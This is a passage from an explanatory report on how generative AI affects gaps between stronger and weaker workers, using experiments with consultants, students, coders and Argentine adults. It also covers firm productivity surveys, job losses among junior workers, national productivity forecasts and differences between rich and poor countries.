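Benzell and Myers argue that this second situation may be common inside firms. Firms tend to hire people of similar overall ability, and among such people, anyone better at one task must be worse at the other. But in the population as a whole, skills usually go together. Among 1,618 Americans, the correlation between maths and verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, was 0.61, and it was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. That fits the narrowing in most experiments, though school tests are a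 crude guide to skills at work.

The model can't explain why AI makes some people worse off, because the workers in it never use a tool that performs worse than they do. Real people do, and the clearest evidence comes from an experiment with very able people.

### The consulting experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1% of applicants. After the consultants did a first task without AI, the researchers randomly gave each of them no AI, GPT-4 (the April 2023 version), or GPT-4 with a short training in writing prompts.

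About half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe in 18 steps, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps than those without it, worked about 25% faster and got grades about 32% higher.

The other half advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to give the answer, but details in interviews with company insiders changed it. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training.

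Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, and users get no indication of which side a task is on. The AI also made wrong answers harder to spot. Graders who didn't know the correct brand rated AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

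Surprisingly, the trained group did worst. The training may have made consultants trust GPT-4 more, and those consultants spent less time on the case, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, consultants who copied most of GPT-4's text did better on the shoe task but worse on the brand case, where those who questioned or amended it did better. The researchers didn't assign these habits, so the more careful consultants may simply have been better at the case.

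People often cite this experiment as evidence that AI narrows gaps. In Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the weaker half of the consultants improved by 31% on the shoe task and the stronger half by 11%. Some reviews give the 2023 working paper's figures of 43% and 17%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared AI users' grades on the shoe task with the same people's grades on the earlier task, but made no matching comparison for consultants without AI. Consultants who scored below their usual level on the first task would probably have improved on the second anyway. After adjusting for AI use, each extra point on the first task predicted only about 0.17 more points on the second, so the first task was a poor guide to who was stronger.

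Grades varied more with AI. The standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. It should have fallen if everyone had handed in much the same AI answer. The experiment is good evidence that AI's effect depends on the task, but much weaker evidence about which consultants gained most.

### What happens in other fields

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify 19 experiments by how AI affected the gap between stronger and weaker performers. They label 11 as narrowing it, four as widening it, one as mixed and three as not reporting it. Benzell and Myers count seven studies that narrowed the gap and three that widened it, but eight of those ten are also among the 19.

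The review concludes that whether AI narrows or widens gaps depends more on a task's ambiguity than on its complexity. AI handles hard questions well when they have clear answers, but vague questions leave more for the user to decide. The labels in the review don't support very well the popular explanation that AI narrows gaps in simple tasks and widens them in complex ones. On simple tasks, AI narrowed the gap in seven experiments and widened it in three. On complex tasks, it narrowed the gap in four, widened it in one and had mixed effects in one.

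Some of the experiments in the review show what this looks like:

| Work | People and tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal writing | 60 law students, GPT-4 | Weaker students' work improved most |
| Advertising copy | 355 college-educated people, GPT-4 | Non-experts improved, while experts did worse when AI wrote the ad |
| Judging from a photo whether someone is over 21 | 732 people, an image model | The performance gap fell by 34% |
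| Maths problems | 349 Korean undergraduates, GPT-3.5 | Scores fell, most of all among weaker students |
| Debating | 129 undergraduates, GPT-4 | Only the strongest debaters gained |
| Telemarketing | 40 sales agents, a custom chatbot | Stronger agents sold more, while weaker ones slowed down |

The maths and debating results fit the idea that who gains from AI depends on judgment. Weaker students couldn't tell plausible wrong answers from right ones, and weaker debaters struggled to separate strong arguments from weak ones. In the photo experiment, among equally skilled people, those with an accurate sense of their own ability gained the most. Knowing when to defer to AI is therefore partly separate from being good at the task.

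The advertising experiment suggests that the tool's design also matters. When AI wrote the ad, experts stuck too closely to its draft and did worse. When it only commented on people's own drafts, non-experts improved and experts weren't harmed.

The explanation is different in telemarketing, where the chatbot made the first contact and passed on only interested customers, leaving agents without easy, routine calls. Stronger agents used the time saved to sell more, but weaker ones were left with harder conversations and reported more stress. This is close to Autor and Thompson's account of the accounting clerks, in which the technology removes the easy part of a job and the rest demands more skill.

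Studies of software developers have found both narrowing and widening gaps. Newer developers at Microsoft seemed to gain most from Copilot, while experienced developers on GitHub accounted for the whole gain from AI-written code. Song and colleagues found that after Copilot's release, a project's core developers gained more than its occasional contributors. Newcomers may save more time on learning the code, but someone who knows the project can better judge whether a suggestion belongs in it. These studies can't show how much each effect contributes.

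### A closer test of the finished answer

Most experiments compare people within one occupation, who tend to have similar schooling. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025, some with little or no education beyond high school and others who had completed more than half of a further degree. Each participant had to reply to an email from an imaginary boss, using several documents to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

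| Score, compared with less-educated people without AI | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, without AI | 0 | +0.55 s.d. | 0.55 |
| Main task, with AI | +1.24 s.d. | +1.38 s.d. | 0.14 |
| Follow-up questions, no AI during the task | 0 | +0.30 s.d. | 0.30 |
| Follow-up questions, AI during the task | +0.17 s.d. | +0.37 s.d. | 0.20 |

AI closed about three quarters of the gap between less-educated and more-educated people, and the remaining gap wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). Less-educated people with AI did better than more-educated people without it. It looks like AI supplied a finished answer, and 64% of the people who used the assistant pasted its text into their reply in full.

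But AI didn't bring everyone to the same level. Only about 13% of the less-educated group and 21% of the more-educated group reached the top scores with AI. More-educated users gave the assistant more detailed instructions and were about 10 percentage points less likely to paste its answer whole. Among people who used the assistant, measures of how they used it accounted for almost half of the variation in scores, though better problem-solvers may write better prompts.

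Everyone then answered questions about the task without AI. People who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less-educated group did slightly better. The education gap did not differ significantly between people with and without earlier AI access (p = 0.40), so there is little evidence that the narrowing lasted even until the end of the session.

People who got a lot of help from AI wrote equally good replies whether or not they spent long on the task. But when they worked without AI, those who had spent longer scored 0.73 s.d. above the comparison group, which had spent little time and got little help. Those who had been quick scored only 0.07 s.d. above it. People chose how long to spend, so part of this difference may reflect interest or ability.

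### Other reasons the results differ

Differences in how much people use AI may partly explain the unequal gains at Microsoft, but they don't seem to explain those in Kenya, in Argentina or on GitHub. Struggling owners in Kenya used the adviser as much as successful ones, the two education groups in Argentina used the assistant about equally, and newcomers on GitHub used AI more and gained less.

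How well people use AI is a more promising explanation. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of AI in education, calls this "AI interaction competence" and finds that training and help with the underlying concepts reduced the variation between users without lowering the average. But the trained consultants did worst on the brand case, so teaching people to write prompts doesn't necessarily teach them when to distrust the reply.

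**Whether AI narrows a gap can depend on what is measured.** In another study in the review, Schwarcz and colleagues tested two tools on 127 law students in 2025. A legal research tool helped narrow the gap in speed, while OpenAI's o1-preview, a general-purpose reasoning model, helped narrow the gap in quality.

Grades also have a maximum, so someone who already gets nine out of ten can improve by only one point. This makes narrowing more likely in any graded exercise. Profits and sales have no such limit, and two of the clearest cases of widening, among Kenyan business owners and telemarketers, involve work that brings in money. But the limit can't fully explain the difference, because customer-support agents' speed had no fixed maximum either, and the weaker agents gained most.

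Studies also use "weaker" to describe very different people. The bottom half of consultants at Boston Consulting Group would rank near the top of almost any other group. Some studies rank people by earlier output, others by time in the job, and Cruces and colleagues rank them by education. The choice of measure matters, as it did in the Copilot trial.

A gap also has to exist before AI can narrow it. Haslberger and colleagues gave ChatGPT to a sample that was close to representative of working-age people in Britain and found no narrowing between education groups, but Cruces and colleagues point out that these groups performed equally well without AI.

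The age of the model matters most where AI was often wrong. The Korean maths students used GPT-3.5, so the harm in that experiment may be due more to the limits of 2023 models than to maths. A model that solves the problems correctly would probably help the weakest students most in the same exercise, at least while they can use it.

Of the possible reasons why studies disagree, chance is the hardest to rule out. Studies that find AI helps stronger and weaker workers equally are less likely to report that result, so published results probably overstate how much AI narrows or widens gaps. Eleven studies found that AI narrowed gaps and four found that it widened them, but these counts don't show how often AI narrows gaps at work, because researchers have mostly tested short tasks that AI does well.

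### What better models and agents should change

If AI mainly supplies finished answers, better models should narrow gaps further. In the hypothetical report example, a model that scores 90 would bring both workers up to 90. But in a job with several parts, the gap can widen again once AI is better than everyone at one part and people still differ in how well they do the rest.

If judgment matters most, better suggestions should help the people with the worst judgment most. Suppose a better model raises the share of good choices from 20% to 40% for the weaker worker in the earlier example, and from 80% to 90% for the stronger one. The weaker worker would then gain 2 points from using AI and the stronger one 17. AI would no longer harm either worker, but it would still widen the gap between them, by 15 points instead of 18. A repeat of the Kenyan trial with a current model could therefore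 show that struggling owners no longer lose money but successful owners still gain more.

If checking AI's output takes up the time it saves, more reliable models should help experts, who have the least to gain from explanations. Agents complicate this by returning whole pieces of work, which gives people more to review at once.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In the Argentine experiment, GPT-4.1 greatly narrowed the gap on a well-defined problem. Among the law students, o1-preview improved the quality of weaker students' work most, but results varied more on the most ambiguous assignment, where some strong students did worse. Both findings fit the idea that better models can supply good answers for a wider range of work, while results on vague tasks still depend on the user. The startup trial of autumn 2025 fits less well, because the work was very open-ended, yet the stronger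 startups didn't gain more.

The frontier has moved quickly in programming. Quispe and Xu report that the best model could fix about 2% of real problems in a standard test of software repairs in late 2023, and more than 70% on a human-checked version of the test by May 2025. METR's two trials suggest that experienced developers have gone from losing time with AI to probably saving some, which is consistent with checking AI's output having been much of the problem.

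AI agents could reverse the early pattern in which beginners gained most. Quispe and Xu describe a model by Ide and Talamàs, which predicts that AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people when it assists them and the most knowledgeable when it works on its own. One reason may be that people who can specify work and check the results can hand over much of it. Catalini and colleagues, whom Quispe and Xu also cite, argue that as AI makes work cheap to do, the main limit becomes how much of it people can check.

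The data on agents don't clearly confirm this prediction. In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study at Microsoft, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more from coding agents than mid-level engineers did, but these figures are only associations. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), a theoretical paper, assumes a similar pattern, in which basic and advanced skills keep their value while AI replaces those in the middle.

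In Quispe and Xu's data, specialists took up more new programming languages than generalists did. They suggest that skill level may be the wrong thing to look at, and that an agent helps most when someone has a lot of unfamiliar work to take on and enough general ability to direct and check it. Their GitHub data record what developers publish, but not how well they checked it.

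## Do these gains spread across firms, workers and countries?

Only a small part of the gains researchers have measured on single tasks has reached firms' results so far. Around the start of 2026, about nine in ten executives in a four-country survey said AI had not changed their firm's productivity. Large firms seem to gain more than small ones, and economists expect rich countries to gain more than poor ones. But in their main comparison, they assume that poor countries will keep using AI as little as they do now.

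### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the executives' firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

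Central banks run the panels in three of the four countries. American and British respondents are unpaid, and staff confirm their identities, so the survey probably has few of the impostors found in paid online surveys of executives. The respondents could still miss a small gain, because many other things change a firm's sales over three years. And if a firm used AI to cut its costs and then cut its prices by as much, its customers would benefit but its sales per employee wouldn't rise.

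The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. American executives were the most optimistic, at 2.25%.

American finance chiefs report slightly larger gains. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives near the end of 2025, most of them chief financial officers. They calculated the implied productivity gain by subtracting the change in employment that executives attributed to AI from the change in revenue. A firm that credits AI with 2% more revenue and 1% fewer staff has an implied gain of 3%.

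The average implied gain in 2025 was 0.6%, and about 0.8% in finance. The World Bank, using an earlier version of the paper with nearly 750 executives, gives 0.8 percentage points for finance and high-skill services together. The executives' forecasts imply an average gain of 1.8% in 2026. These figures are rough because respondents chose from ranges, so an answer of "1 to 5%" counts as 3%.

The median firm had an implied gain of zero in 2025, according to the paper's online *AI Survey Appendix*. Most executives in the four-country survey may therefore have seen no effect, even though the average gain was 0.6%.

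When Baslandze and colleagues asked directly about output per worker, the executives put the 2025 gain at 1.8%, three times the implied figure. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that finance chiefs may be optimistic, but that the main reason for the gap is probably a delay of about a year before AI spending produces revenue. The gain executives reported for 2025 matches the implied gain they expected for 2026, which supports the delay explanation. But the 2026 figure is also the executives' forecast, so optimism could explain the match too.

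### A 4% gain in Europe

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used financial records as well as survey answers from about 12,000 European firms for 2019 to 2024. Firms that used AI sold about 16% more per employee than others of similar size and age in the same country and sector. The gap shrank to about 3% when the researchers also accounted for profits, debt, assets and investment, so most of it arose because stronger firms were more likely to adopt AI.

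To better isolate the effect of AI, the researchers matched each European firm with five American firms in the same sector and size class that were similar in investment, innovation, financing and management. If most of the five used AI, they treated the European firm as an AI user, whether or not it actually used AI. The idea is that the American firms' choices don't depend on anything specific to the European firm. With this method, the estimated gain in labour productivity from using AI is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 8%.

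Part of the 4% may come from good management rather than AI. The method matches firms that innovate and track their performance closely with American firms that do the same, and those are more likely to use AI. Such habits probably raise productivity on their own, and the final regression doesn't control for them directly. The survey also asked about "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in general, which includes older machine learning, so the 4% is not an estimate of what chatbots do for a firm.

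### Why faster tasks may not make a more productive firm

If a software company's developers use AI to write twice as many changes, but its reviewers can check only as many as before, the company releases the same amount of software and the queue for review grows. The company gains only if it also speeds up reviewing, or if developers use the time they save for something else of value.

Many firms also use AI too little for it to matter yet. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, they would gain the equivalent of 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

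Gains are smaller in field experiments than in controlled trials, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that they are generally smaller still in natural experiments, where researchers observe a change they didn't arrange. They attribute some of this to organisational inertia. Open-source developers shifted time from managing projects to writing code after they got AI, while traditional companies often changed little about how they worked.

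Firms that do reorganise may become less productive before they become more productive, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including machines and labour.

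A second method, meant to isolate the effect of adoption, put the loss at about 44%. McElheran and colleagues don't consider that loss typical, because the estimate applies to plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, and those plants were probably among the least prepared.

The plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs of disruption. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices that had worked before. Younger plants did better, and those with one standard deviation more AI use had about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. The growth estimate includes only plants that survived, and the data don't show when the average plant breaks even.

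Factory AI of that period, such as cameras that inspect products, takes far more work to install than a chatbot. In the survey of finance chiefs, subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of small firms' AI spending and 54% of large firms'. Most firms using generative AI therefore probably face a smaller dip, though a company that rebuilds its work around agents may face a larger one.

### Larger firms gain more

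Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the effect separately for four sizes of European firm:

| Employees | Effect of AI on labour productivity | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | −5.9% | No |
| 10–49 | −4.1% | No |
| 50–249 | +4.0% | No, but close |
| 250 or more | +7.9% | Yes |

The estimates for the two smallest groups are negative but too imprecise to show that AI harmed them, and there is no sign that they gained. Large firms can spread the cost of preparing data and training staff over more sales, and firms that invested more in either gained more from AI. The AI effect was about six percentage points larger for each extra percentage point of assets spent on training, and 2.4 points larger for each extra point spent on software and data. Few firms could spend an extra 1% of their assets on training, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the relationship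 than to how much a firm should spend.

AI has raised productivity in China more in large firms, in firms that were already more productive, and in provinces that export more, according to the World Bank's review of the research. One study in the review, by Luo and colleagues, found that AI raised productivity only in provinces with well-developed markets, finance and digital infrastructure. It measured AI by patents and investment, which reflect the development of the technology better than its everyday use.

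The American finance chiefs' answers imply gains for 2026 of 2.4% at firms with 500 or more workers and 1.6% at smaller ones. Spending per worker doesn't explain the gap, since the median small firm planned to spend more on AI per employee ($357) than the median large firm ($258). Companies with several sites may have a further advantage, since McElheran and colleagues found that plants without AI were more productive when they belonged to a company that used it elsewhere.

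The World Bank finds that the gains are most concentrated among the companies that make AI. Many countries supply parts, minerals and data centres, but a small number of firms capture most of the value.

### Are junior workers paying for the gains?

A firm can use a productivity gain to produce more, or to produce the same amount with fewer people. The clearest evidence of lost jobs concerns young workers. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16%. This means their employment ended 16% lower than if it had moved in line with the comparison group's, not that 16% of them were fired.

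del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut hiring in this age group by 13%, with graduates of middle-ranking universities hit hardest. These studies cover junior workers in many occupations. Software developers are one of the groups for which the World Bank says researchers have documented job losses, along with clerical workers and recent graduates.

The cause is hard to establish because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when American interest rates were rising quickly and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Both would have hurt junior developers even without AI. The payroll study accounts for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as a general hiring freeze. It is less able to rule out shocks that hit junior developers harder than their colleagues, such as moving basic programming work abroad.

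Gupta and colleagues tested some of these explanations in their study of startups. The fall in staff remained when they left out technology industries, and they found no significant effect of how easily a job could be done remotely or abroad. Startups shrank mostly because people left, whereas large listed companies mainly hired less. Many who left took lower-paid jobs that were less exposed to AI.

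By contrast, a study of Denmark by Humlum and Vestergaard found that, as of 2024, chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment, for workers or for workplaces. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put any effect below 1%.

These results don't necessarily conflict. If 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations made up 1% of a country's workers, a 16% fall in their employment would cut total employment by only 0.16%, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. The Danish data also come from an earlier period and a different labour market.

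The losses so far look smaller outside rich countries. Huang and colleagues, in research for the World Bank, tracked online job postings in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, postings for jobs that AI could easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries, while the fall elsewhere was small and not statistically significant. But some of the jobs at risk are unusually valuable to poorer countries. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. In South Asia, monthly listings for the most replaceable white-collar jobs fell by about 20%.

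There is less evidence on pay, and very little on junior developers' pay. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI raised average wages at European firms by about 3%, with no change in employment. They take this as a sign that workers have shared in the gains, but average pay also rises when a firm replaces junior staff with senior staff, even if nobody gets a raise.

Investors expected owners to gain from AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite research showing that firms whose workers were highly exposed to AI gained about 5% in value relative to other firms in the two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Finance chiefs at large firms expected cuts, and those at small firms expected slight growth.

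### More code is not more output

Technology companies often publicise how much of their code AI writes. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at 20% to 30% in April 2025. These shares measure how much the companies use AI, but AI saves no time if engineers spend as long checking the code as they would have spent writing it.

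The amount of code is also a poor measure of these gains. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote more lines but took longer to finish their tasks.

Gupta and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, code contributions on GitHub rose 64% more at startups with greater exposure to AI. These startups' chance of ranking in the top quarter for sales rose by 20%, for example from 25% to 30%. The two figures are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but reporting only the code figure would make the gain look much bigger. The researchers could match only 20% of the startups to GitHub and 45% to sales records.

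The leading AI companies are unusual users of their own products because they get the newest models first, employ people who know how to use them, and have a commercial reason to advertise the results. Their output may show what other software companies will achieve later, but it is weak evidence of what a bank or a small web agency gains now.

### How economists forecast a national gain

Most forecasts for whole economies start from a simple formula:

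productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Under Hulten's theorem, if delivery makes up 5% of an economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.5% more productive.

The best-known forecast is Daron Acemoglu's, from his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. His calculation runs as follows:

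| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of the economy | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Tasks affected (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saved on an affected task | 27% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% |
| Total cost saved on an affected task (27% × 53.5%) | 14.4% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

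The 27% is the average of the 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% gain among customer-support agents. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images). Both inputs predate coding agents, and either could now be much too low.

If half of the exposed tasks were worth automating, the gain would be 1.4%. If AI also saved twice as much labour on each task, the gain would be 2.9%, which is still less than 0.3% a year. To predict a boom, a forecaster has to assume that AI affects far more than a fifth of the economy's work, or add something that the formula leaves out.

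The formula counts existing work that becomes cheaper, but not new products or faster scientific research that raises productivity everywhere later on, so it could understate the gains. It also works best for small changes. On the other hand, it could overstate the gains because it leaves out the cost of reorganising and assumes that people whose tasks disappear find other work that is just as productive.

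Other forecasts are much larger. Aghion and Bunel, using a similar approach with more optimistic inputs, estimate about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's rate. Briggs and Kodnani estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity for ten years, which compounds to about 16%. Their figure would exceed Acemoglu's even if they agreed with him about AI, because labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment per worker.

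National statistics can't yet settle the argument. The World Bank cites an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson that American labour productivity in 2026 was 2.2% above a forecast from January 2020, and attributes the difference to AI. But that forecast predates the pandemic, which brought remote work and a surge of new businesses, so some of the difference probably has nothing to do with AI.

### Rich countries and poor countries

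The World Bank applied Acemoglu's approach to 52 countries and found that advanced economies would gain more than twice as much productivity from AI as emerging and developing ones. About two thirds of the difference comes from lower adoption in poorer countries and one third from lower exposure.

The calculation assumes that exposure and adoption stay at their current levels, so the productivity gap it produces mostly reflects today's gap in use. If rich countries gained 2% and poor ones 1%, fully closing the adoption gap would raise the poor countries' gain to roughly 1.7%. The calculation also assumes that adoption is even across industries, but firms in information technology and professional services use AI far more than others.

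The World Bank also reports what such gains could do to growth in the 2020s:

| Average annual potential growth | Without AI | Least optimistic scenario | Most optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 4.1% | Not given | 4.9% |

Even in the most optimistic scenario, poorer countries as a group would grow faster than rich ones, but by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9, so they would catch up much more slowly.

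### The case for small firms and scarce skills

The optimistic view is that AI could matter most where experts are scarce, because people there have fewer alternatives. An American company with a tax question can ask its accountant, so a chatbot saves it some time and a fee, but a shop in a town without an accountant gets an answer it couldn't otherwise have had. The World Bank makes this argument, giving the example of advice for farmers who rarely see an agricultural adviser.

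Some of the experiments fit this argument. On the cross-border shopping platform that Fang and colleagues studied, AI raised sales most where customers had previously had no live help. In the Argentine experiment, less-educated people with AI outscored more-educated people without it. But the usefulness of advice depends on the owner's ability to act on it, as the losses among struggling Kenyan businesses show.

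Small firms also have less to reorganise. A new business can build its work around AI from the start instead of replacing an older system, and it can rent the tools for a monthly fee. In the startup experiment, founders who studied AI cases earned nearly twice as much revenue, which supports this argument for startups. The European figures are evidence against it, because firms with fewer than 50 workers had no measurable gains, but most of those firms were already established and the data end in 2024.

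Firms in poorer countries expect more from AI than American firms do. In the World Bank's 2026 survey, firms in six developing countries expected AI to raise their output by 11% over three years with the same workforce, compared with 7% among American firms. The developing-country answers ranged from 2% if AI develops slowly to 21% if it develops quickly. These are expectations rather than measured gains, and the American figure is about three times what American executives told Yotzov and colleagues, who asked a different question.

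Poorer countries could change their forecast most through faster adoption. The World Bank estimates that rapid technical progress would raise the share of their jobs exposed to AI about fourfold by 2035, while rapid adoption would raise the share of people using it nearly twentyfold. In the scenario the Bank considers more likely, use in low- and middle-income countries would grow more than tenfold, but it would grow by more percentage points in rich countries, widening the gap from 24 points to 46.

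Companies that could speed up AI adoption are already appearing in developing countries. The World Bank identified about 3,600 AI startups there, and 72% of them adapt existing technology for other businesses, in fields such as health, finance and education. Fewer than 1% are trying to advance AI itself.
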